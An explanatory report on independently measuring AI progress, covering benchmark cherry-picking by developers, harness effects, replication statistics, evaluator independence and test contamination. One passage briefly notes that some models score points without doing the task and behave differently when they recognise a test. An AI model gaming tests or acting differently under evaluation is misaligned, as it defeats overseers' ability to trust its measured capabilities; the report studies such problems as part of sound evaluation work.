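# Measuring AI progress independently of the companies that build it

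## What it means to measure AI progress independently

Measuring AI progress means quantifying how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. The measurements might cover the computers used to build it, the tasks it can do, or the people and firms that have adopted it. Investors use them to value companies, governments to decide what needs a law, and forecasters to estimate where a trend will be in two years. Many of these measurements come from the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

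A self-report is a figure that a company measured and published about itself or one of its models. Self-reports are often accurate, but companies choose which figures to release. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and describes safety claims as resting entirely on tests run by the companies or on vendors they picked. "Entirely" is a bit strong for released models, which anyone with an account can test, but it is close to right for unreleased ones.

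### Inputs, capability and deployment

"Progress" covers three things. Inputs are the chips, electrical power and money that go into AI. Capability is what a model can do. Deployment is who uses AI and what effect that use has.

Compute, capability and deployment often rise together, but they can also change separately, so using one as a stand-in for another can mislead. A company might double its stock of chips but use the new ones to serve customers rather than to train a bigger model. A better training method can raise capability on the same hardware. A lab may hold a strong model back for months, so capability rises before deployment does. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that most tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real jobs involve other people, shifting goals and arguments over whether the work was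 any good. So the capabilities that researchers can measure may increasingly differ from the ones they care about.

Outsiders can track data centres and the use of AI more easily than capability. Data centres are hard to hide because they are large buildings with large power supplies. Use leaves traces with customers, employers and payment firms. Testing a model's capability requires running it, and the company decides who can do that.

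### Training compute, benchmarks and harnesses

The most widely used measure of inputs is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that peak reached in practice, and the running time. For example, a company that runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of peak uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia publishes the chip's peak speed, but the other three factors are usually known only inside the company training the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what it regards as too commercially sensitive to publish.

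The standard tool for measuring capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A famous one is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. Guessing scores 25%. As Lee recounts, the best language model scored 43.9% when MMLU came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it's hard to get much above 93% without cheating. By April 2026 companies had stopped reporting MMLU scores. Benchmarks tend to start out too hard to separate models, become informative for a while, and end up too easy.

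A model's benchmark score also depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and spending limits used to run the test. One harness might require an immediate answer, while another might include solved examples, let the model reason in steps, or provide a calculator and several attempts. The same model can score differently under each, so a percentage is incomplete without a description of the harness.

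### Which benchmarks developers highlight

A company announcing a model can choose which of hundreds of benchmarks to report. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (May 2026) recorded by hand every benchmark that 11 prominent American, European and Chinese developers named in announcing 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in a single release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in a little under half of the announcements. Anyone comparing two companies' models would often struggle to find enough shared tests.

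Developers also categorised the same benchmark in different ways. The creators of LiveCodeBench describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the release announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In 36 cases, a developer scored its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created; OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. Criticism of a benchmark did little to deter companies from using it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in announcements came after that report.

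Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress that suits their market position. The counts support the claim of fragmentation well, but the claim about purpose is an interpretation. Some of the fragmentation surely reflects differences between the models, since the sample includes image, audio and video generators, for which coding tests would be irrelevant. The study also left out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany many releases.

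*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence that developers were tuning models to the tests they report or reporting scores strategically. It split benchmarks into those on which a frontier lab had published at least one score and those on which none had. It then estimated each model's capability from each group separately and compared the gap between the two estimates with the gaps that random splits produced. The test is crude because a single published score puts a benchmark in the first group, and a null result can't rule out individual cases. The result is still some evidence against large, industry-wide inflation of capability.

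### How a true figure can mislead

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) goes through several launch announcements line by line. The models are long outdated, but the methods are still current. In its launch post for GPT-4o, OpenAI chose to include only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 shortly before. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four.

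The same post shows what choosing the settings can do. It gave GPT-4o 88.7% on MMLU, a score the model got while reasoning step by step, next to rivals' scores obtained without that help. Under the rivals' conditions GPT-4o got 87.2%. A caption mentioned the step-by-step prompting but left it unclear that the other models had gone without. Anthropic had done something similar with its choice of opponent, setting Claude 3 Opus against the scores of the original GPT-4 from March 2023 when OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. (Chan thought Opus slightly the better model anyway, which is a useful reminder that a skewed comparison can still point the right way.)

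A company can also test a special version of its model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" for the 2025 Llama 4 models and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could therefore be real even if no single model achieved them all.

Companies can also delay or omit information that readers need to judge a result. At the end of 2024, OpenAI promoted its o3 model partly on its score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and had agreed with its maker, the research group Epoch AI, to keep the partnership quiet until o3 came out. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the benchmark. This doesn't make the score wrong, but readers would have wanted to know about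 the partnership when deciding how much to trust it. Readers also lack relevant information when a company holds back a poor result until a better model is ready, or never publishes it.

A company's tests can also understate what its model can do, because the company has reason to prefer a low score when the capability is dangerous. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objects that OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which sets a much higher bar for significance, when they were parts of one task. By Chan's reading, the results taken together did show an effect.

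Fabrication, unlike cherry-picking, means reporting a score that no test run produced. Chan considers outright fraud rare and specific benchmark claims "almost always correct", even under a misleading headline. Repeating a test under the stated conditions will expose an invented score but reproduce a cherry-picked one, so detecting cherry-picking requires running the tests the company left out. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers report lower scores than developers on some benchmarks. A gap alone doesn't show whether the cause was selection, a different harness or something worse.

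### What a measurer needs from the company

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It also requires that the evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and that their institution be able to keep operating. In one of the paper's cases, a 2025 international testing exercise, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model, so the Kenyan team may have had no way to repeat the tests it helped design. Across the twelve African projects in the study, evaluators who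 controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent.

In practice, a measurer's independence from a company depends on how much it has to ask the company for. The five things to look at are access to the model, funding, data, the choice of method, and permission to publish. The table shows who controls each of these for four kinds of measurement, ordered from most to least dependent.

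| Measurement | Model access | Funding | Data | Method | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own score | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Evaluator with privileged access | Company, by agreement | Often outside donors; company may cover computing | Partly company | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Evaluator, subject to company limits |
| Evaluator using the public product | Company, on the same terms as other customers | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
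| Satellite image of a data centre | Not needed | Analyst | Imagery supplier | Analyst | Analyst |

The second row is the hardest to judge because so much depends on the contract. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their offices. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which Transluce published that November, describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and can read their raw reasoning. It takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and may ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused.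 An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted version.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that the pilot isn't comparable to employee-level access. The pilot's terms also fall short of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which would limit redactions to a short list of critical interests such as security and customers' privacy. Anthropic's arrangement sounds more generous. The company says it has begun giving "employee-like" access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR will publish its results.

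Evaluators can have ties to a company that don't appear in a contract. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's own independence standard. On the standard's checklist, evaluators state whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the company or a direct competitor. In a METR assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the truthful answer was still "No". At the scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, competing interests from the previous 48 months count. Bak-Coleman also worries about evaluators who hope to be invited back, and about donors with stakes in AI companies. Adan and colleagues take a different view of donors, counting a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls and a company's free credits as only partly so. Bak-Coleman's examples establish that the checklist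 misses some conflicts of interest, but not that any finding was biased.

Testing the public product avoids most of this but gives a narrower view. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model questions and read the answers but can't look inside. They can't test what the company hasn't released, and the company can change or withdraw a model at any time. Chan mentions an older OpenAI model that outsiders can no longer test.

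Outsiders can use satellite images without the company's cooperation, and the company can't easily stop them, but the images don't show how well a model reasons. In general, the less outsiders depend on the company, the less of the model they can see, so the most independent methods aren't necessarily the most useful. Laws may ease this trade-off somewhat. Kalkar and colleagues describe independent evaluation today as relying on the goodwill of a few companies, but Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028.

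### Why redundancy matters too

An independent measurer can still be wrong. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results provided little evidence for an upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the central estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. An error of that size can occur without a conflict of interest, and a disclosure policy would not fix it.

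Using several evaluators makes it less likely that a serious flaw in a company's figure goes unnoticed. Suppose each of three evaluators has a one-in-five chance of missing the flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three rely on the same faulty test, the chance stays near 20%. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to embed more than one organisation, with differing viewpoints, and to let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. Having more than one evaluator also means that measurements can continue if one loses its access or funding.

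Measurements of inputs, capability and deployment can also serve as checks on one another. If a company overstates its computing power, other people's records of the chips it bought and the electricity it uses can reveal the discrepancy.

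## Rerunning benchmarks outside the labs

The most direct way to check a company's benchmark score is to run the benchmark again. Anyone with an account and some money can do this if the model has been released and the questions are public, and several organisations do it routinely. Their scores mostly agree with the companies' own on simple question-and-answer tests, but on tests where a model has to work through many steps, two scores for the same model can differ by 30 points or more even when both were measured honestly.

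### The steps of a replication

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, is one of the easier benchmarks to rerun. Epoch AI uses it as the main example in a guide to what can go wrong.

Rerunning a benchmark starts with getting access to the model, usually through an API, which lets a program send questions and collect answers. Many companies sell access to their own copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and some of these copies work badly. Epoch AI ran several open models on the GPQA Diamond benchmark through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. Others rejected requests that came too fast. One never received the correct setting for how much OpenAI's open model gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels of effort. A tester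 who doesn't look at the individual answers will record faults like these as the model's mistakes.

The replicator then configures the harness, the program that runs the benchmark. Its settings include the temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each word) and the token budget, which caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may write, including its reasoning. Four widely used harnesses for GPQA Diamond, two of them from OpenAI, all word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. A model that runs out of tokens before answering gets no credit. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test, and several services that host it allow fewer.

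A model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. But scores varied by about that much even when the settings stayed the same, so the prompt's wording may have made no difference.

Scoring is simple for a multiple-choice test, where a short program picks out the letter the model chose. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against a set of checks. Some other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can noticeably change the scores.

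Finally, the replicator computes a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, and compares the new score with the company's figure. For a single run, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 84.5% of 198 questions right has a standard error of √(0.845 × 0.155/198), or about 2.6 percentage points. Repeating the test averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it can't remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

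### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI has compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores of eight models, using the best-performing model it had tested from each developer. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
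| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (third party's score) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI used a z-test, which divides the difference between two scores by its standard error, to judge whether each difference was bigger than chance would explain. For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or about 0.55. If the two scores measured the same thing, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 59% of the time. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance produces only 5% of the time. None of the eight differences came close to that threshold, and Epoch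 AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare.

The test is weak, though, so the GPT-5 result doesn't rule out a slightly inflated score. With a standard error of 2.2, a gap has to reach 4.3 points (1.96 × 2.2) to be statistically significant. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an exaggeration, the true gap would need to be about 6 points, which is (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.2. If OpenAI had padded GPT-5's score by 3 points, the test would have had only about a 28% chance of detecting it.

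Pooling the models gives a more precise estimate. Without Mistral, the seven differences add up to 8.0 points, an average excess of about 1.1. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is the square root of the sum of the seven squared errors, divided by seven, or about 1.0. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to +3.1 points, so an average inflation of 5 points on this benchmark is very unlikely, but 1 or 2 points is possible. The company's figure is higher in six of the seven comparisons, and coin tosses would produce six or more one time in 16. This is weak evidence of inflation at most, and it has an innocent explanation, since developers know which settings suit their own models.

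Comparing results question by question would probably make the analysis more sensitive. Much of each standard error reflects the small number of questions, but Epoch AI and the companies used the same 198, so that part of the error should largely cancel out. This comparison would require the companies' answers to each question.

A company could still have inflated one model's score by a few points, and models that Epoch AI didn't include could have larger gaps. A rerun also can't detect contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers will score just as well when Epoch AI runs the test as when its developer does.

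The harness makes little difference to modern models' scores on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found much larger effects on agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to take a series of actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on another test, tau-bench, differed by 23 points depending only on which API connected the model to the test. Even the companies have trouble running these benchmarks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties.

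### The gap in o3's FrontierMath score

The best-known gap between a company's benchmark result and an independent rerun involves OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark whose creation OpenAI funded. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said the model could solve over 25% of the problems, when every model then available scored below 2%. Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released the following April and got about 10%, BusinessGhana reported.

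The 15-point gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. A score of 25% on 180 problems has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and a score of 10% on 290 problems has one of about 1.8. The standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the gap is roughly four standard errors.

Epoch AI offered several possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or given the model more computing time per problem. It may also have used an older set of 180 FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290. The model had changed too. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and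 everyday use.

OpenAI had disclosed some of this. Chen had attributed the high figure to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the December results included a lower score that matched what Epoch AI later found. The 25% was probably accurate for a model and an amount of compute that customers never got. Still, anyone who used it to judge the released product would have overestimated its score by a factor of two and a half.

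### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

A more recent gap is easier to explain because the same organisation measured both scores. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win. The score depends on both the share of games completed and how many actions the model needs compared with people.

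In July 2026 OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which criticised the test's official harness. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI switched on two features that its own products use. One kept the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

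ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features available for Claude. OpenAI stood to gain from the change, but ARC Prize then tested the idea itself. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it on two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness adds the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

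The pattern held for other models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |

Both columns are legitimate, but they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through the same bare interface, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would experience. Comparing scores across the columns can mislead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so comparing the adapter's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would give the wrong order for that harness.

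Mixing standard and adapted scores also distorts the pace of progress. The official standard score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing Sol's standard score with Astra's adapted score of 99.9% turns a 55-point improvement into one of 92 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for having "declared the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence) based on the 99.9% score. The title overstates the harness's role, though. Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, so most of the difference between the two adapted scores must come from the model.

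Scores also depend on reasoning effort, the setting for how much thinking a model does before it acts. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. Across all six effort settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. A model that can retain its reasoning apparently needs to think much less at each move.

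### Missing settings in published results

ARC Prize could explain the gap because it controlled both tests. Most readers have only a published score, often without the information needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked which settings were reported with each. It found 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations, of which 202 (95%) were published without the temperature, the maximum answer length, or both.

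Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. That is the difference between getting about one problem in seven wrong and about one in 90. Reuel and colleagues think differences in setup are the likely cause, but nobody can tell which differences without the settings.

For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and a third party had reported, third parties disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers disclosed none. Of all combinations, 98.2% had a score from only one party. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare organisations on the same measure, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons.

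That last figure probably overstates the disagreement. The threshold makes no allowance for sampling error, and the software matched benchmark names correctly only 77.4% of the time in a check, so some of the compared scores may come from different tests. In one of the paper's examples, one organisation reported a benchmark score of 20.9% for a model labelled Llama 3.2, and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two may not have tested the same one. The shortage of settings is a firmer finding, although the collection doesn't cover every published result.

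### When the product won't take the test

A company's product rules may prevent outsiders from replicating a benchmark result even when they have the right settings. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes outsiders' attempts to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic hadn't released. Automatic filters checked every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts. The API returned a refusal instead, and testers could choose to retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

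The switch was easy to miss because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log rather than in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators differed in how they scored questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. This affected about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall Vals score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the model's GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank on that test from 2nd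 to 94th.

The gap between those two GPQA scores means that Opus 4.8 supplied about 38 of the 93 points. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science well, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers. Customers can still use the higher score to estimate how often a user who accepts Opus 4.8 as a substitute gets a correct answer, and the lower one to estimate how often Fable 5 itself provides one.

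Dropping the refused questions isn't a full solution either, because they cluster in certain subjects and removing them changes what is tested. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, therefore also compares rival models on only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. With the substitute's work included, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%.

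ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize wasn't willing to hand over its private questions. It has since obtained a score for Fable 5.2. Anthropic could also adjust the filters at any time, which would change the scores even if the model stayed the same. By the time The Batch's article appeared, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, so nobody outside the company could repeat any of the tests.

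### Costs and current replicators

Many outsiders can afford to rerun GPQA Diamond, because 8 to 32 runs of its 198 questions produce about 1,600 to 6,300 short answers. Even so, Epoch AI used only four runs per model to save money when it compared hosts, and the company OpenRouter donated the credits for the tests on its platform. Staff time adds to the cost, since testers often have to experiment with a host until they can reproduce a known score.

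Agentic tests cost far more. ARC Prize lists the cost of a single run of GPT-6 Astra as between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the harness and the effort setting. The twelve runs it reported cost about $359,000 in total. Running each one eight times, as testers commonly do with GPQA Diamond, would cost nearly $2.9 million. Few academics could afford that, so scores on expensive benchmarks tend to come from fewer runs. The adapter, which is the more realistic harness, cost less than the standard one at every effort setting because the model could reuse its earlier work.

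Artificial Analysis reports costs alongside its scores. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) puts the cost of running GPT-6.2 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about $4 per task. Costs are useful to know because a company can often raise its model's score by paying for the model to think longer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum effort setting but tied with GPT-6.2 Astra, at 62, when set one level lower. Epoch AI's combined scale also scored the two models equally. These outside measurements support only the conclusion that the two companies were about even that November.

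Replicators like these test rival models without selling any of them. Their scores can be sound, but companies can still choose which ones to publicize. Mowshowitz lists indexes from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI among the charts in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra. He adds that OpenAI had, as usual, picked charts that flattered its models, including one that showed how much Fable 5.2 costs at its maximum setting.

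Publishing results quickly is harder without the companies' help. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, and ARC Prize published its GPT-6 Astra results on launch day, which almost certainly required early access as well. A replicator that uses only the public product has to wait for the release, so its results come out after the press has reported the company's own figures.

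## Keeping test questions secret and checking which model was tested

Even a careful rerun can misrepresent a model. The model may have seen the questions during training, or the company may have submitted a different version from the one it sells. Some models score points without doing the task, and some behave differently when they recognise a test. A rerun tends to reproduce these errors, so finding them requires new questions, control over the machines, or a close look at what the model did.

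### How contamination happens and how to detect it

Contamination usually starts when researchers post a benchmark's questions and answers online for others to use. People quote them in papers and forum threads, and the programs that gather training text from the web copy those pages. Developers try to filter out known benchmarks, often by deleting any passage that shares a long run of words with a test question, but this can miss translations and rewordings. Practice problems modelled on the benchmark can also bring its questions into the training text. If a question and its answer appear together often enough, the model can learn to produce the answer without solving the problem.

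Researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

The standard way to detect whether a model has memorised test questions is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether it does worse on them. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write roughly 1,200 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while most of the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text word for word also tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised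 it.

A drop can also mean that the new questions are harder. One way to check is to test a model trained before the old questions came out. Suppose a recent model scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, while the older model scores 70% and 66%. The older model can't have memorised the old questions, so its 4-point drop is a rough estimate of the difference in difficulty. That leaves about 6 points of the recent model's drop unexplained. Small tests can't reliably distinguish a gap of that size from chance, though. With 200 old questions, 200 new ones and scores near 85%, the gap has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it would have to reach 7 points to be statistically significant.

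Paraphrasing questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it is a weaker check because a model that has memorised an answer may still give it when the question is reworded. Changing the numbers so that the answer also changes works better.

A gap that remains after these checks shows that the old score overstates how well the model handles new questions of the same type. It doesn't show that the company cheated, since the old questions may have entered the training data by accident, in a huge collection of web pages. The lack of a gap doesn't prove much either, because a company that trains its model on thousands of similar problems may raise its scores on both the old and new questions without making the model better at other mathematics.

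### What a private test still gives away

Evaluators protect tests by keeping the questions from developers (a "held-out" test), writing new questions after a model's release, or running the model on their own machines. However, most leading models run only on their makers' servers, so evaluators have to send the questions there to test them.

| Protection | What it prevents | What the maker receives when the model runs on its servers |
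|---|---|---|
| Private questions and answers | Web crawlers copying the test | The questions and the model's attempts, but not the answer key |
| New questions after release | The tested model having trained on them | The same, in time to train the next model |
| Evaluator's own machines | The maker seeing the questions | Nothing, because no query reaches the maker |

Withholding the answer key gives limited protection, because a company that sees the questions could pay experts to solve them or have a stronger model do it. Agentic tests reveal more, since every file and error message the model reads also passes through the company's servers. The evaluator has to rely on the company's promise not to keep the material or train on it, which is why ARC Prize wouldn't test Claude Fable 5 on its private games. ARC Prize calls one of its question sets "semi-private" because a few outside parties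 may have seen the tasks.

Evaluators can solve this problem by running the model on their own computers, but they need a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. For other models, the company would have to hand over the weights or agree to an arrangement in which neither side sees the other's secrets.

Epoch AI avoids contamination in another way, by testing models on unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. All the solutions came after June 2026, the latest training-data cutoff that developers had given for any tested model, so none of the models could have memorised them. That protection will end for the solved problems as newer models train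 on the solutions.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems were also unpublished, but OpenAI, which had the most prominent score on them, had most of the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only ahead of the o3 announcement that December. When Epoch AI then disclosed the involvement, it did not say who owned the problems or who could read them.

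Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI either. Epoch AI said the contract would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying. In January 2025 a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, had apologised. In a reply to the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. It also pointed to a holdout, a set of problems "unseen-by-OpenAI", as a way to verify scores independently.

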